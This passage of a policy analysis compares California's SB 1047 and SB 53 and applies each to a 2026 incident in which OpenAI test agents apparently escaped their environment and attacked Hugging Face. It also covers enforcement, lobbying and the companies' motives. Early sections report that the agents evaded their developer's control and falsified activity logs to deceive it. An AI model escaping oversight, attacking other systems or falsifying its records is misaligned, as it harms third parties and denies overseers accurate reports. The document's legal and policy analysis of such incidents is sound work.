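The second part is open to argument, but SB 1047 would probably have required a report. Capable hacking models with their safety filters off had reached the internet, and their developer did not know they were attacking another company. While that lasted, the risk of a much larger attack was plainly higher than if the models had stayed in the test environment. OpenAI could still have argued that the agents were only trying to get test answers, that Hugging Face had stopped them, and that the episode revealed an existing danger without increasing it, so Wiener expressed more confidence than the word "demonstrably" allows.

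Developers had 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If OpenAI had to report only once it linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, the state would have heard at about the same time as the public. But The Next Web describes a breakout that lasted months before the attack. If what OpenAI noticed in May was already a serious failure of its controls, the 72 hours would have started then, and a report could have reached the state before the attack.

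#### SB 53 in July 2025

The case for a report is clearest under the July text, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under that text, a loss of control counted as reportable if it caused "damage to rights in money or property". A company that has to investigate a break-in, repair its systems and work out whether attackers took private data has probably suffered such damage.

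The July text also covered a model that used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Falsified activity logs fit this description if the agents meant to mislead OpenAI, even if no harm resulted. OpenAI would have had 15 days to report them to the Attorney General.

#### SB 53 as signed

The September amendments narrowed the definition of an incident in three ways. Theft of a model's parameters, previously an incident in itself, now counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Loss of control must also cause death or injury, and property damage no longer qualifies. Deception counts only if it happens in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as limiting certain categories to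 incidents that "actually result in harm". That is accurate for theft, but loss of control already required harm in July.

The hack clearly falls outside most of the final definition. No one is known to have died or been injured, and there is no public evidence of catastrophic damage.

Whether the law covers the agents' deception is a closer question. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but the exclusion covers only deception during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking ability, and nothing in its account suggests that it was also testing whether the agents would falsify their logs.

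The remaining issue is whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of that risk includes models that carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the definition also requires a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, and an attempt to cheat on a test falls some way short of that.

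Snow's answer is therefore defensible but not clearly right. He gave it on 10 August, before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the falsified logs. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company, which is true but does not address the deception category.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
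|---|---|---|---|
| Model escapes control | If it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Theft of model parameters | If it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Always | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer | No separate category; may count as a failure of controls | Always, outside a test for deception | Outside such a test, if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
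| Report to | Attorney General, in 72 hours | Attorney General, in 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days |
| Hugging Face hack | Probably reportable | Very probably reportable | Not reportable, according to the state; arguable on deception |

Newsom's veto is only part of the reason the state received no mandatory report. Before legislators narrowed it in September 2025, Wiener's second bill would very probably have required one.

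### Enforcement after the hack

Some states responded to the hack without relying on a frontier AI law. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it had failed to confirm its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). On 21 August, Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama had no comprehensive frontier safety law, but it could investigate without waiting for an incident report.

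California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported in the autumn that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. He sued the company on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices and accused the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were. Bonta also accused it of building agents without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect users, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

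California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, according to the title of the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The remedy in SB 53 is a fine, so the request for an order must rest at least partly on other law. SB 53 allows this because it preserves the state's rights and remedies under existing law.

The lawsuit shows that California still had power over OpenAI after the veto of SB 1047, since Bonta could investigate, demand documents and ask a judge to change how the company works. It also shows that disclosure was not enough for the state, which ended up asking for the kind of court order that SB 1047 would have provided. The main difference is that Bonta sued four months after the hack, whereas under SB 1047 he could have sought an order before it if he had known that OpenAI's tests were insecure.

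He might not have known. SB 1047 required annual outside audits starting in January 2026, so an auditor might not have finished the first one by July, or might have missed the weakness, as OpenAI did.

SB 1047 would at least have applied to the test. Its duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and reasonable care began before training, although many of its other duties began only when a developer used a model for something beyond training and "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI would have had to take reasonable care that its models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including while it tested them. A court could have considered whether it was reasonable to remove a model's safety filters in an environment the model could get out of.

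### Was the veto a mistake?

Wiener called the veto a setback when Newsom announced it in 2024. After the hack, he said that the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong. In July 2026 he still defended SB 53 to KQED as a strong law, designed with Newsom to be "meaningful and impactful" and to win the governor's signature. By September, Mission Local counted him among those who thought in hindsight that blocking SB 1047 had been a mistake. The two views are compatible, since SB 53 can be useful and still be weaker than the bill it replaced. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in looking prescient, but the comparison of the texts independently supports his claim about reporting.

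A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". That estimate fits the timetable for independent audits, which SB 1047 would have required from January 2026 and Illinois will require from January 2028. Calvin also thought the bill would have let California start building a system of audits and would have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control.

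Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered that the governor had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so.

#### It passed

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while SB 1047 never took effect. This is a good defence of Wiener, who had to write a bill the governor would sign, and of Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53. It does not defend Newsom well, because the Legislature had also passed SB 1047 and only his veto stopped it.

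This argument is also less persuasive for the September 2025 amendments than for the bill as a whole. Newsom might have refused to sign a bill with SB 1047's duty of care but still have signed one with the July definition of an incident.

#### It produces evidence

Singer, Bateman and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on putting SB 53 into practice. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a state may lock in rules that don't work if it acts too early, or leave people exposed if it acts too late. SB 53 lets companies choose their risk management practices and makes them disclose the evidence behind those choices. Governments can then check the companies' claims and write better laws.

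Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the Working Group whose approach the report recommends, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, now works at OpenAI. Michael Chen has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. The report states that all three did their work on it before moving. The moves are worth knowing about because the report favours an approach that lets companies design their own safeguards, though they don't refute its argument.

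The record so far only partly supports the argument. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on documents that SB 53 requires, and state officials may be learning things from the confidential summaries that the public can't see. But Hugging Face, OpenAI and researchers OpenAI invited made public the most important evidence of the year, about how OpenAI's agents escaped and cooperated. If the state's reading of the law is right, SB 53 did not require any of them to reveal it.

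Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The work they say remains includes better reporting of serious incidents, a stronger system for evaluating models, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. They also say the law empowers governments to verify what companies say, which is generous given that it provides for neither audits nor a right to see unredacted frameworks. The amount of verification will depend on choices California has yet to make, such as how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports.

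#### It can be amended

Extending a disclosure law is easier than creating one because the agency, the companies' compliance staff and the reporting forms already exist. Legislators could restore the July 2025 definition of an incident by changing a few lines. OpenAI's August 2026 request for amendments suggests at least one former opponent of state regulation would accept some extension.

Amending a law still takes time, and legislators are most likely to do it after something has gone wrong. The Legislature apparently did not change SB 53 before its session ended, about six weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach.

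The annual review built into the law won't fix the problem either. By 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which concern which models and companies the law covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators will have to take that up themselves.

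## Do the positions reflect principle or commercial interest?

Critics have accused companies on both sides of acting from self-interest. They say large companies support safety rules because the rules hurt smaller rivals more, and that opponents praise regulation in general but reject bills that would bind them.

### The two accusations

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a letter about SB 1047 on 2 August 2024, before the final amendments. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that large software companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle the bill's certification rule, whereas startups would have to pay for outside counsel. He expected the rule to concentrate the AI market and benefit big tech. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had a commercial interest in the bill.

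Ramaswamy did not accuse any company of wanting that outcome, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, did so in October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

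A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He said Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This second argument is weaker, because Anthropic could want startups that build products on Claude to succeed and still want those that train competing models to fail.

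"Principally responsible" is an exaggeration. Anthropic withheld its support from SB 1047 until legislators amended it, and endorsed SB 53 only after the final amendments.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after Amodei defended Anthropic on X against criticism from another investor, Gavin Baker. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Sacks then warned that "a DMV for AI" would leave models waiting for approval. Amodei's claim fairly describes which companies SB 53 covers, but it overstates what Anthropic gave up, because the law mostly required things the company already did.

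Opponents faced the accusation of commercial interest earlier. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Goldman (2024) noted that some of the pushback came from companies and AI leaders who had previously called for regulation. A year later, Transformer observed that the industry's complaints had changed with the bill. In 2024 opponents warned about liability and harm to small companies, and in 2025 about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Transformer that some opponents were "just never going to be happy".

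New complaints about a new bill are not evidence of bad faith, since the new bill may have different faults. A company's response once legislators have met its objection is more revealing. Meta had complained that SB 1047 would hold it to standards that did not exist. SB 53 let each company choose its own tests, and Meta still did not support it.

### Who the bills covered

Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047's $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several startups it funded had raised more than that to train their models. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, while the money a startup raises also covers salaries, failed experiments and running the product.

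The firm also named three existing models as over the bill's threshold, but it compared them with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The threshold for a new model was 10^26 operations, and the firm named no model above it.

Ramaswamy expected falling computing costs to bring many startups under the bill. He compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. Those controls measured only computing speed, while SB 1047 also had a cost test, so it would not have covered a startup that trained a model with 10^26 operations if doing so cost only $20 million. Ramaswamy was right to worry that the draft set no cost threshold for fine-tuning, and the August amendments added one of $10 million.

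SB 53's revenue test treats young companies differently. The table applies both laws to four hypothetical developers.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model below 10^26 operations | Exempt | Exempt |
| Model above 10^26, $60 million of computing, $50 million in revenue | Exempt | Basic transparency report and incident reports; no fines |
| Model above 10^26, $150 million of computing, $50 million in revenue | All developer duties | Basic transparency report and incident reports; no fines |
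| Model above 10^26, $150 million of computing, $700 million in revenue | All developer duties | All developer duties |

The third row matters for nonprofits as well as startups. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that SB 1047 could affect models trained by public bodies, philanthropic organisations or coalitions of researchers. SB 53 would impose only the lighter duties on most of these groups.

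SB 53 therefore places heavier duties on Anthropic than on a small rival with a powerful model, an outcome the Working Group worried about with companies like DeepSeek. A company trying to use the law against startups would have wanted the heavier duties to fall on them. Anthropic's 2024 requests on thresholds and fine-tuning would also have helped smaller developers. Its later concern that a compute threshold might miss some powerful models may be less favorable to them, since a fix could bring smaller companies under the law.

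### What compliance costs

SB 53's main running costs are staff time for writing frameworks, assessing risks and filing reports. Suppose, for illustration, that these cost every large developer $5 million a year. The revenue figures for Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Anthropic's come from Amodei and from a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, and are "run rates", meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

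| Company | Yearly revenue | Share taken by a $5 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at SB 53's threshold | $500 million | 1% |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | $7 billion | 0.07% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $65 billion | 0.008% |
| Meta, 2025 | $201 billion | 0.002% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $403 billion | 0.001% |

If the true cost were ten times higher, each company would spend ten times as large a share of its revenue, but the ratios between companies would stay the same. A developer at the threshold would still spend 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic did in August 2026. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz are therefore right that fixed costs favour large companies. The exemption removes most of this disadvantage for startups, though a company growing past $500 million in revenue would face it.

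The same arithmetic counts against the idea that Anthropic was seeking protection from competition. In the autumn of 2025, when it was defending SB 53, a fixed cost would have taken about 29 times as large a share of Anthropic's revenue as of Meta's, and 58 times as large a share as of Alphabet's. Any advantage the law gave to larger companies would therefore have gone to Anthropic's biggest competitors.

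Complying with SB 53 also cost Anthropic little extra because it was already doing much of the required work. Transformer described the law as requiring documents that most of the covered companies already published, "albeit inconsistently". Such a company can support the law at little extra cost, while rivals that do less face new requirements. In 2025 the clearest example of such a rival was xAI, whose first safety framework consisted largely of placeholders.

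Anthropic said openly that it wanted the same rules for everyone. A company that cares about catastrophic risk would want this, but so would one that simply did not want cheaper competitors to undercut it.

### What a purely commercial company would have done

Commercial interest can explain any decision if every possible benefit counts, including good publicity and easier recruitment. A testable version is that companies care only about the costs a bill would impose on them and their rivals. They would then oppose new duties and liability, but support rules they already follow if their rivals do less. The table compares this prediction with each company's record.

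| Company and bill | Commercial prediction | What happened | Which explanation fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Weaken the bill, then oppose it or stay silent | Asked for changes, then told Newsom the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Both for the requests; principle for the final letter |
| Anthropic, SB 53 | Support | Endorsed it | Both |
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | Oppose | Opposed it | Both |
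| OpenAI, SB 53 | Seek an exemption | Asked for a broad safe harbour and took no formal position | Commercial interest |
| OpenAI, stricter SB 53 in 2026 | Support duties it has already taken on | Asked for monitoring and cybersecurity rules | Both |
| Google, SB 1047 | Oppose | Registered as "oppose unless amended" | Both |
| Google, SB 53 | Let associations bargain | Registered no position; associations bargained | Both |
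| Meta, SB 1047 | Oppose, especially over open-weight models | Attacked the bill; registered "concerns" | Both |
| Meta, SB 53 | Let associations bargain | Registered no position; associations bargained | Commercial interest, slightly |
| xAI, SB 1047 | Oppose or stay silent | Musk endorsed it; xAI took no public position | Principle for Musk; too little evidence on xAI |
| xAI, SB 53 | Oppose or stay silent | No public position | Commercial interest, slightly |

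Most of the record is consistent with both principle and commercial interest. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, for example, could reflect a desire to avoid liability or a belief that only the federal government should regulate weapons risks.

Anthropic's August 2024 letter to the governor is one of the exceptions. The company had already won the amendments it was going to get, and the bill would still have exposed it to audits, fines and lawsuits. Staying silent would have served its narrow financial interest better than telling the governor that the bill was probably worth its costs. But if Anthropic had acted purely on principle, it would have had good reason to ask him to sign.

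Musk's endorsement also went against xAI's interest in avoiding regulation. xAI's silence on SB 53, a milder bill, is harder to explain on principle.

OpenAI's 2025 safe-harbour request fits the commercial explanation best, because a company worried only about duplicate rules could have asked California to accept equivalent rules.

### OpenAI's request of August 2026

OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 is the hardest case to judge. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that compliance costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He expected younger developers to lose time hiring safety teams, buying technology, and setting up internal policies and review committees.

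OpenAI had used this argument against state rules in August 2025, when it wrote to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later it asked for duties that would cost more. OpenAI has described the new safeguards as needing "meaningful compute" and "substantial engineering work", though Quiroz-Gutierrez gives no dollar figure.

Whether the new duties would create a moat depends on which companies they cover. If legislators put them in SB 53's heavier tier, developers with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt, including most of the "smaller upstarts" Kimura had in mind. If the duties applied to every frontier developer, his argument would be much stronger. OpenAI's position on an exemption would be good evidence about its motive. The company asked California to spare small developers in 2025, so wanting them covered now would be suspicious.

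OpenAI had more to gain against its large rivals. Kahn reported that after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold while it added controls. Those delays would hurt OpenAI less if Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had to adopt similar controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez also pointed out that the request could help OpenAI persuade regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. It needed to, because Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation of the company the same day.

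The safety explanation fits these facts just as well. OpenAI had learned from its own models that a system can attack other companies before it is released, and SB 53 did little to address that risk. A company that wanted to close that gap would have asked for much the same amendments. Kimura accepted that the rules might both protect OpenAI and be necessary: "Both of those statements can exist at the same time."

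Legislators can judge the amendments without first settling the companies' motives. Kahn compared AI rules with food safety rules in San Francisco, which large restaurant chains probably find easier to follow. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and their customers are safer. Restaurants are much cheaper to start than frontier AI companies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many AI developers would survive strict rules. But it shows that a rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. California can reduce that advantage by exempting small firms.

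### Lobbying in California

Companies that hire lobbyists in California have to disclose what they spend. The figures come from CalMatters, except Google's and Meta's for 2024, which draw on LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $11 million by the end of September | Over $3.5 million |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000 from July to September | At least $4.6 million |
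| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | Over $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | Over $200,000 |

Google spent most of its 2024 lobbying money on issues other than SB 1047. Of the $10.7 million it spent from July to September, $9.75 million went to two associations that ran advertisements against bills that would make technology platforms pay for news. That left less than $1 million for everything else, and Google's disclosure listed more than 30 bills. Wiener told LAist that the company's effort against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online.

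Nobody outside the companies can tell exactly how much they spent on either bill. California doesn't require them to link particular lobbyists to particular bills, as CalMatters (2025) explained, and money paid to a trade association can appear in the totals twice. Meta spent a record amount on lobbying in 2025, the year of SB 53, but the Legislature had more than 50 AI bills before it that session.

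OpenAI's small lobbying totals don't capture all of its influence. Transformer cited a report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections in about a year. Higher spending is not a sign of opposition, since Anthropic reported spending more than OpenAI in 2025 and supported SB 53.

Companies also donate to nonprofits at the request of politicians. In 2025 Meta made 34 such payments in California, totaling $1,245,000, some of them at Newsom's request. His spokesperson told CalMatters that the payments do not influence the governor's decisions. Google made one payment of $10,000 at the request of Wiener, the author of both bills.

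### Campaign money

Meta put far more money into elections. In July 2025, the month Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53, Meta transferred $20 million to a new committee supporting California candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google also each gave $5 million that year to another committee, California Leads. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups in the state's 2026 legislative races.

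Wolffe (2026) reported in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that California Leads spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats over more left-leaning ones. Almost all the candidates favoured by the new technology-funded committees won. Analysts quoted in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* attributed most of the victories to safe Democratic districts. The money could still decide which Democrat held the seat. In one Assembly primary, interest groups including Meta and Google spent $9.2 million to promote Mark Pulido and attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader who had been well ahead of him in her own polling. Pulido reached the general election and won.

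The largest national network, Leading the Future, began with at least $100 million. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* lists the network's first donors as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and two other investors. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of a rival network that favours AI safeguards.

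Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked both networks through federal records. According to a summary of the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost in June, but he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

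Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending $7.4 million by 26 October and keeping $34 million in reserve. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI committees lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that the pro-AI groups had struggled to turn money into victories.

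The most quoted totals combine two industries, cryptocurrency and AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the two industries' committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency, so these results are stronger evidence about that industry than about AI.

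Campaign donations show what sort of legislators a donor wants, but not why. Someone who believed that AI rules would harm the public would fund the same candidates as someone protecting profits. Anthropic's donation could also reflect either principle or commercial interest, since it helps candidates who support the kind of law Anthropic has endorsed.

The donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are more awkward for his company. OpenAI backed the amended RAISE Act, while a network he had helped to fund campaigned against the bill's author. Brockman's money is not OpenAI's, just as Musk's post was not xAI's position. Still, legislators deciding how seriously to take OpenAI's support for state laws can reasonably ask why its president helped to fund that network.

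### The employees who backed SB 1047

On 9 September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting it. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal.

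Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a count of 37 signers who worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Their signatures carry more weight than those of Anthropic's staff, such as co-founder Chris Olah, because these 37 were publicly disagreeing with their employers. OpenAI's employees had particular reason to be nervous because the company had previously made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares, although it had backed down after a public outcry.

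The statement is good evidence against the claim that companies could not do the testing SB 1047 required, since some signers worked at the companies that would have had to do it. It is weaker evidence about why their employers opposed the bill, because executives can believe that testing is possible and still object to lawsuits over how well their companies did it. The 37 signers also chose to take part, so their views are little evidence of what most of their colleagues thought.
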